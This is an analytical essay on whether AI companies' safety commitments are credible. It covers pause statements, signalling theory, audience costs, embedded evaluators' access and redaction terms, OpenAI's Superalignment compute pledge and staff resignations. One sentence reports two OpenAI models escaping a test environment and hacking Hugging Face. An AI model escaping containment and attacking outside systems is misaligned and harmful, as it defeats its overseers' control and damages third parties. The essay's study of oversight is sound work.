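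Favaro and Clark were more guarded about what Anthropic itself would do. If there were systems for verifying that developers had really slowed down, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is closer to a forecast than a promise, and no such verification systems existed. They wrote that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but they didn't propose answers. They also argued that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change who was in the lead.

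Four days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). One of its goals, they wrote, should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They didn't say who would decide when a slowdown was needed, or what OpenAI would do if the organisation was never created. They were more definite about the company's own goals, which included building an automated AI researcher and accelerating the economy.

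Many readers thought Anthropic had asked for more than it did. TechCentral.ie made this mistake in its headline, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause" while preparing to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* was closer to the text, reporting that the company had said developers should be ready to slow down.

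In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI objected to both companies' statements. ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, AI that is more competent than humans across the board. It accused the companies of being deliberately vague to "curry favor with multiple opposing audiences, while making no concrete commitments". On this account, employees and politicians who worry about AI can read the statements as sharing their concern, while investors and technology enthusiasts can read them as support for faster development. ControlAI pointed to a CNN interview in which Clark, asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, said the company would keep building. It also argued that OpenAI had asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but warned against it by 2025.

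Some readers replied that ControlAI had cut Clark's answer short. He had gone on to say that he was driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake, and that people might want a brake at some point. They also argued that wanting the option of a pause is a clear position, even if people confuse it with wanting a pause now. Someone who expects AI to go well with the right precautions could easily want the option without wanting to pause now. Anthropic had also made one concrete commitment, to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies in the following months and publish what came out of them.

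ControlAI was right that neither company had called for a pause or bound itself to one. Its claim about motive is harder to establish. Anthropic's public statement is weak evidence that the company tells different audiences different things, since investors and safety advocates could both read all of it. ControlAI also says that Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as a path to a decisive advantage. Private pitches would be much better evidence if they left out the dangers that Anthropic describes in public.

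If Anthropic meant to please everyone, it didn't succeed. ControlAI thought the company had avoided calling for a pause, while the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) criticized it for bringing the idea back. Some of these readers assumed the worst, unlike the voters in the survey experiments.

Vague wording united people more successfully in July, when more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) called the language careful and "slightly vague", and quoted a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause. People can sign a request to build such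 tools whether they hope to use them soon or hope never to need them, which is the kind of agreement Eisenberg had in mind.

ControlAI had predicted that the companies would do little differently. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, but it may have had reasons other than the June statement. By then, two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had also made an earlier, firmer promise to halt work on models it classed as Critical.

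OpenAI's language became stronger. In September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki called for "extreme caution". In a later policy statement, OpenAI said it would advocate for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", which it could do for years without ever slowing down.

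## What makes a promise believable

OpenAI gives up almost nothing by promising to advocate for ways of slowing AI development. A firm that wants people to believe a stronger promise has two main options. It can do something that would be too great a sacrifice for an insincere firm, or it can arrange to be worse off if it breaks the promise.

The economist Michael Spence worked out when an expensive act is informative in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, the more productive workers get the education because they spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The others would have to spend 1.5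 for the same raise, so they don't. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if nobody learned anything useful at school. Any requirement between 1 and 2 works. Below 1 everyone gets the education, and above 2 nobody does, so employers learn nothing.

An act can therefore be expensive and still be uninformative. If Larkfield spends $50 million on a biosecurity laboratory, the purchase may show only that it has the money. The laboratory is evidence of Larkfield's intentions only if a careless firm would find the same purchase less worthwhile, perhaps because it would gain less from being believed. A delay for safety testing may be a better signal, since a firm that has already built its safeguards loses less time than one that has yet to build them.

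Thomas Schelling, another economist, was more interested in how people bind themselves. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines someone who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's final offer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller knows it. Schelling also points out that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue.

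### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon compared the two approaches in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government that wants to show it will defend an ally can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whether or not it fights. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat, so that its own citizens will punish it if it backs down. The table applies the distinction to Larkfield.

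| | What Larkfield does | When it pays | What an observer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Says it takes biological risk seriously | Never | Little, if Larkfield would say so anyway |
| Sunk cost | Builds the laboratory | At once, whatever it does later | Being believed is worth a lot to Larkfield |
| Hand-tying | Promises customers refunds if it releases a model that failed its test | Only if it breaks the promise | Larkfield expects to keep its word, and now has another reason to |

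The $50 million is a sunk cost, so it doesn't affect what Larkfield will want to do later. If a test goes badly while a rival is about to launch, Larkfield can't get the money back by waiting. The refunds, in contrast, make a release more expensive just when Larkfield is tempted to go ahead.

In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though Fearon was puzzled that some real leaders do. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A leader who ties their hands loses nothing if the threat succeeds, whereas a government can't get back what it spent on mobilizing. But a leader who has made it harder to back down may end up in a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Similarly, Larkfield may have to hold back a model when waiting does no good.

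A promise is also more believable when the penalty for breaking it falls on the person who decides whether to keep it. A president who breaks a promise can lose the next election. If Larkfield breaks one, its shareholders pay for the refunds, and the executive who approved the release may have moved to another company by then. Even a penalty that is large for Larkfield may therefore have little influence on the executive's decision.

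### When a firm breaks its promise

Suppose Larkfield gains g by breaking a promise and loses L if people recognise the breach, which happens with probability q. If it cares only about these gains and losses, it will break the promise when

g > qL

So the promise holds as long as the temptation to break it is no greater than qL. For example, suppose L is $100 million. A breach of Larkfield's precise promise, with its 10-point limit and published results, would be obvious, so q might be 0.9. For the vague promise that it "may consider" a delay, q might be 0.3.

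Larkfield will keep the precise promise as long as breaking it would gain no more than 90, but will keep the vague one only up to a gain of 30. If a rival's launch makes an immediate release worth 60, Larkfield keeps the precise promise and breaks the vague one. The vague wording weakens the promise as much as cutting the penalty from 100 to about 33 would under the precise wording.

These numbers are invented, and L probably depends on the wording too, because people may be angrier about a plain breach than a debatable one. L also has to include only the extra penalty for breaking the promise, beyond what Larkfield would suffer for the same act if it had promised nothing. If its model helps someone start an epidemic, people will be furious whether or not it had made a promise.

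The value of q is the probability that people find out what happened times the probability that they then agree it was a breach. If each is 0.5, q is only 0.25. Letting outsiders see more can raise the first probability, but usually only clearer wording can raise the second.

### Do people punish broken promises?

Political scientists use the term audience costs for the penalty that citizens impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment. Michael Tomz measured these costs in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), using a survey experiment with more than a thousand American adults. All participants read about a country that invaded its neighbour while the United States did nothing. Some read that the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out, while others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back. Among those who read about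 the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president's handling of the situation, compared with 33% of the other group.

The difference of 16 percentage points measures something like L, since the president did nothing in both versions. It was larger among politically active people, who have more influence over governments. But some respondents may have disliked the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) separated that reaction from disapproval of inconsistency, and concluded that experiments like Tomz's may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. Hardly anyone would resent an AI company for promising to be careful, so only the disapproval of inconsistency applies to AI companies. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) also found that presidents lose less approval for backing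 down if they say they have new information, which AI developers nearly always have.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), they looked for these costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason they give is that leaders think it unwise to make threats that clearly commit them, so they rarely risk punishment. Another is that citizens care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said, so people who never wanted a war will forgive a president who avoids one.

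The historical record alone can't settle this. Kenneth Schultz had already pointed out in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) that leaders who fear a penalty will avoid it, so historians will rarely see it even if it is large. But Snyder and Borghard's first reason fits AI developers well, since developers also avoid wording that would clearly oblige them to stop. The second reason suggests that customers who like a new model won't mind much that its developer once promised to test it for longer.

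### An early attempt to read AI companies' signals

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Besides tied hands and sunk costs, the report covers instalment costs, which a speaker continues to incur over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but may later recover.

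Imbrie and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision not to release its Claude model until another company had put out a similarly capable product. They took the delay as a credible sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a rush to market, because the company gave up revenue by waiting. Their reasoning is sound, but outsiders could not observe the delay as it happened or check how much revenue Anthropic lost, and a young company might have had other reasons to wait. The sacrifice also did not bind Anthropic later. About three years after Claude's release, the company withdrew its promise to pause even if other developers did not.

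### Letting evaluators in

An outsider who works inside a company is more likely to notice a broken promise. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He called this the key step in making it possible to verify commitments to slow down. In CSET's terms, the access is an instalment cost, because the company gives up staff time and secrecy for as long as the evaluators stay. It could also tie the company's hands, depending on how much the evaluators can see and publish.

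Companies had previously kept the right to block publication. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, but the reviewers knew as they wrote that it could.

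On 15 October, Anthropic changed its terms for independent evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. However, it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

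A company's power to redact can greatly limit what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, not just information in listed categories. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. This worry is reasonable, since the evidence outsiders need to judge how fast a company is improving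 its models is often evidence that would also help its rivals.

Even so, METR could tell the public things that nobody could have worked out from Anthropic's public report. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

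In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish the review despite this unfavorable finding.

In September, before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also doubted METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR can't fine Anthropic or halt a training run, but for a promise to be believable, breaking it only needs to harm the company that made it. If Anthropic removed METR after an unfavourable report, people would notice that much more easily than a failure to "strongly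 consider" a pause. Reducing METR's access gradually would be less conspicuous, although METR could describe the change in its next report. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Such support might make the evaluators harder to remove.

OpenAI has kept more control. In September, Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would examine its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one of the agreements in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a few models and selected safety tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can request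 redactions of non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce also can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level covers models it may not have released. If Transluce found signs of a breach in such a model, it could tell the board's committee, which receives the complete report, but it couldn't tell the public.

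Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has somewhat stronger publication terms. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can similarly report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights constrain OpenAI a little because the evaluators can make its refusals public.

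These pilots expire, so OpenAI can end them without removing anyone. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. If the assessment never happens, OpenAI can blame scheduling or a change of priorities, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the reason was an unwelcome report.

The gap between Altman's promise and the pilots is a small test of audience costs, and people noticed it almost at once. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards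 exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, so it can still describe the pilots as a first step. Mowshowitz concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment, but he was glad it existed and praised the choice of assessors. By the end of November, the visible penalty was small, amounting to some critical coverage.

Better access does little to make a promise believable if nobody can interpret it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) would rather have evaluators produce and publish new evidence than audit the existing claims. In the breach condition, even perfect access could not raise q above the chance that people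 agree a breach took place.

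## Safety promises as signals to staff and recruits

A company's own researchers can often see whether it rushed a test or gave the safety team the computers it asked for, whereas METR's evaluators needed an agreement before they could look inside Anthropic. These researchers are also scarce, they can leave for a rival, and many of them care about safety for its own sake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Someone who believes that will want to know what an employer plans to do about it.

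A safety promise can make hiring cheaper. Suppose a researcher would work for a careless developer for $1 million a year, or for a careful one for $800,000. A developer that persuades 50 such researchers that it is careful saves $10 million a year.

A careless firm would save as much as a careful one by making the same promise, so the promise is informative only if it costs the careless firm more. The extra cost comes when the staff find out that the firm is careless. Suppose 20 of the 50 then resign and replacing each costs $400,000, for a total of $8 million. If they find out after six months, the promise has saved the firm only $5 million, so it would have done better to be honest. If they find out after a year, the promise has saved $10 million, which is $2 million more than the cost of replacing them.

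Vague wording helps a careless firm because staff take longer to conclude that it has broken its promise, and those who remain unsure are less likely to resign. A recruit should therefore give more weight to a promise that a new employee could check within a few months than to one that comes due in four years.

### Do workers accept less pay from a responsible employer?

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested this on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Burbano first posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked 434 workers for the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. Most of them had just read about the company's donations to charity. She then drew a payment at random, and only workers who had said they would accept it could do the job, so nobody gained by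 overstating their price.

Workers who had read about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for those who had not, a difference that was only marginally significant. The effect came almost entirely from workers with perfect approval ratings, who asked for about 7 cents more than other workers if they had not read about the donations, but less than 1 cent more if they had.

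In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, where freelancers bid for jobs. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company sought to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment". Their bids averaged $73.10, 44% less than the other applicants' average of $130.59. A few very high bids account for part of the gap, which fell to about $33 when Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for differences between applicants. The message also mentioned excellent service to consumers, and Burbano couldn't separate the effects of the two claims.

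The start-up's statement is about as vague as a safety commitment can be, and the company in the first experiment didn't exist. So a firm can apparently get workers to accept lower pay even if it doesn't mean what it says, at least at first. But these workers were applying for short jobs and had little time to learn what their employer was like. An AI researcher may stay for years, and can ask friends at the company before joining.

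Workers may also respond for selfish reasons. In the first experiment, workers who took the company's donations as a sign that it would treat them well asked for less money. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a safety promise could attract people who mainly want an honest employer. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found in a later set of experiments that a message about charitable giving made gig workers more willing to do extra work, and that the most public-spirited workers responded most.

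A developer that seems to make safety promises in order to recruit people may put off some of the people it wants most. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* makes a similar argument about charitable incentives, which it says can send workers a negative signal because workers care why a firm offers them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made one of its best-known safety promises in a post that was partly a job advertisement. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company announced that a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It invited machine learning experts to apply even if they had never worked on the problem. It also promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

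Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, limits which experiments a researcher can do, so recruits could learn something from the pledge about their own jobs as well as about OpenAI's values. Leike promoted the pledge on Twitter, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so the promise seemed to cover compute that OpenAI had yet to acquire.

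Even the team didn't know exactly what OpenAI had promised. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table compares these readings with each other and with the larger promise that some readers may have understood. Its figures are only illustrative, based on the assumption that OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and doubled that total every year.

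| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

On these numbers, the most generous reading would give the team 15 times as much as the least generous ones. In the first year, OpenAI could have given the team 20 units or 1 and claimed to be on track either way.

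Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received far less in quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

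If OpenAI promised 20% each year, it broke its promise within months, but if it promised most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody can say for certain before July 2027 whether it kept its promise. Closing the team doesn't quite settle the matter, because the announcement said that many teams would contribute, and Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI moved the researchers into its wider research arm. But it is hard to believe that recruits would have found the pledge attractive if OpenAI had told them to expect 1% in the first year.

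OpenAI may still have meant its pledge in 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November of that year, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, then lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right that Sutskever's loss of influence made the shortage worse, the pledge depended on having a powerful advocate. A schedule with amounts would have given Leike specific terms to cite once that advocate was gone.

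The staff could see what was happening but had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back vested equity if they criticized the company. After Vox reported on these terms, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Such terms give a firm more time to recruit people with a promise it isn't keeping.

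### What Anthropic's staff said about its policy

When Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, critics accused its staff of making the old policy sound firmer than it was. The text had always allowed the company to revise it, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects many of these complaints.

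When someone complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. He has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. That fairly describes his reply, but a reader deciding whether to trust Anthropic could easily have inferred that the lines would stay fixed.

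Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic of using its commitments to recruit people who cared about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He thought that talk of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more in recruitment, but that the policy "definitely played some role". He also said that in 2023 and 2024 many employees had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he counted himself among those who had acted poorly.

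Other critics said that people had chosen careers based on the pause commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. He couldn't recall encountering this firsthand.

Karnofsky's experience is weak evidence about what recruits heard in 2023, because he wasn't at Anthropic then. Thomas's admission is stronger evidence, since it reflects badly on both him and his employer. But Karnofsky has a point about careers, because the specifics that Mowshowitz collected are mostly about what employees said, not about who took a job because of it. Someone who joined Anthropic for its mission, pay and colleagues can't easily say whether they would have turned down the job under a weaker policy, which is why Burbano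 had to assign her messages at random.

Anthropic could benefit from the firm promises people heard in conversation while keeping the flexibility of the written ones. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because employees who want to believe in their company tend to describe its promises generously. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussions of something like the new policy by January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it, so a recruit that year might have learned more by asking about the drafts than by reading the published policy.

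### Does it help when people leave?

Employees who think their company has broken its word can punish it by resigning. Jacob Coxon did so on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed. In early October, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. He wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

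A few days later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls that he used to tell himself that catastrophic risks were remote, because he loved his work and wanted to continue it. If researchers at AI companies do the same, those who stay to watch for problems may gradually stop noticing them.

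But resignations also remove the people most likely to notice a broken promise. Suppose Larkfield has ten employees who care enough to expose a breach, and each has a 20% chance of discovering any particular one. If their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will discover it. If three resign and each departure makes embarrassing news, the chance falls only to 79%. If seven resign, it falls to 49%. So a few public resignations may discipline a firm without weakening monitoring much, but if everyone who cares leaves, nobody will be left to report the next breach.

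The effect of a departure also depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure somewhat reduced Anthropic's ability to build models but probably had little effect on monitoring. Robinson's job was to tell the public about safety, and OpenAI now has to find someone else to do it. Joe Benton explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he is joining METR. He can keep judging Anthropic's claims there, though only with as much access as the company allows.

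Past resignations have had modest visible effects. At least six other safety researchers left OpenAI in the months around Leike's departure in 2024. The company promised to fix its exit agreements, but that followed a press report, and it still disbanded Leike's team. After Robinson left, OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and improving its monitoring of models, without saying whether his departure was a reason. That same week, it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests, so its internal checks could still stop a product.

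Coxon said that researchers see the hazards but keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. That belief also gives their employers less reason to fear resignations. A researcher who holds it may forgive Larkfield for releasing a risky model if a rival is about to release one too.

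## Keeping options open while rivals race

A firm that binds itself hopes to change a rival's behaviour or its own. Larkfield might promise to hold back a risky AI model so that its rival feels able to wait too, or so that its own executives don't rush the model out next year. By promising, it gives up the chance to decide later, when it will know more about the model and the rival.

Barbara Spencer and James Brander (1992) studied this trade-off in *Pre-commitment and Flexibility*, for firms that don't yet know how strong demand will be. In a simple case, two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price is a + u minus their combined output. Here a is the usual strength of demand, and u is a surprise that averages zero and has variance σ². A firm that fixes a large output before it learns u leads its rival to produce less, and earns a²/8 on average. If both firms wait to learn u,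 each earns (a² + σ²)/9. So committing early pays only if

σ² < a²/8

With a = 100, committing earns 1,250. Waiting earns about 1,156 if demand typically varies by 20 and about 1,389 if it varies by 50, so a firm gives up more by committing when it has more to learn by waiting.

AI developers have a lot to learn, which favours waiting before they commit. A firm that commits to going slowly may also tempt its rival to speed up, whereas a firm that commits to a large output makes its rival cut back.

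Suppose Larkfield is considering a promise to hold its next model for three months. If it doesn't promise, both companies will release at once, which is worth 30 to Larkfield, counting its profit and what it would pay to avoid a disaster. If it binds itself and the rival waits too, it gets 60, because both have time to fix their safeguards. If it binds itself and the rival goes ahead, it loses customers without making anyone much safer, and gets 10. When the chance that the rival waits is p, binding pays if

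60p + 10(1 − p) > 30

which means p must be above 0.4. At p = 0.6 the promise is worth 40, and at p = 0.2 it is worth only 20.

Larkfield could also promise to wait only if the rival does, which would get it 60 if the rival waits and 30 if the rival doesn't. This looks better than either alternative, but the rival may be waiting for Larkfield to go first, and each company has to be able to check whether the other has stopped.

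Some evidence suggests that rivals respond to each other's promises. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. But publishing a framework or copying a popular practice requires relatively little sacrifice, so neither example shows that a rival would give up three months of sales.

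### Binding one's later self

Larkfield may want to bind itself even if no rival is watching. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses a similar problem, in which a person decides how much to save. The person expects to learn later how badly they need money, but also to be tempted to overspend, and no rule can distinguish real need from temptation. The best rule always includes a minimum level of savings. Under certain conditions, chiefly that the probability of greater needs doesn't fall too steeply, the best rule consists only of this minimum, and the person may save any amount above it.

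A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Larkfield's next model will need between 2 and 10 weeks of safety testing, with every length equally likely. Only the executives in charge at the time will know how many, and under pressure they will want to stop two weeks too early. The loss is the square of the difference in weeks between the testing done and the testing needed.

| Rule | Average loss |
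|---|---|
| Test for as long as the executives think appropriate | 4.0 |
| Test for exactly six weeks | 5.3 |
| Test for at least four weeks, and longer if the executives choose | 2.7 |

The minimum testing period wastes time when a model needs only two weeks of testing, but it prevents the worst shortcuts. When a model needs a long test, the executives still use what they know about it to decide how long to test.

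A company can keep its options open without being vague if it states exactly the minimum it promises to do and says openly that it will use its judgment about the rest. This weakens the argument that companies need vague wording to stay flexible. But a minimum is useful only if it rules out something the company would otherwise do, and if the company can't lower it when it becomes inconvenient.

### A race with one winner

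In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, and more care slows it down. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care, so a winner with care of 0.4 causes a disaster 60% of the time.

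A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses care s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a little less than s − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The other team therefore stays behind as long as

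s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a care level of up to 0.4. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, that limit falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that additional teams can make a disaster more likely. Information about capabilities can too, because teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, take fewer risks. This complicates the case for developers publishing more about their progress.

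These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish gets everything, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that taking more care always slows a team down. In reality, several companies sell similar models at the same time, a company in third place can have a serious accident, and customers may prefer a model that stays within its instructions. The results also depend on the assumption that teams can't make agreements and don't face a regulator.

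### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has moved from binding itself towards keeping its options open. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The exception for rivals was narrow. According to GovAI, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely, and AI could help prevent it.

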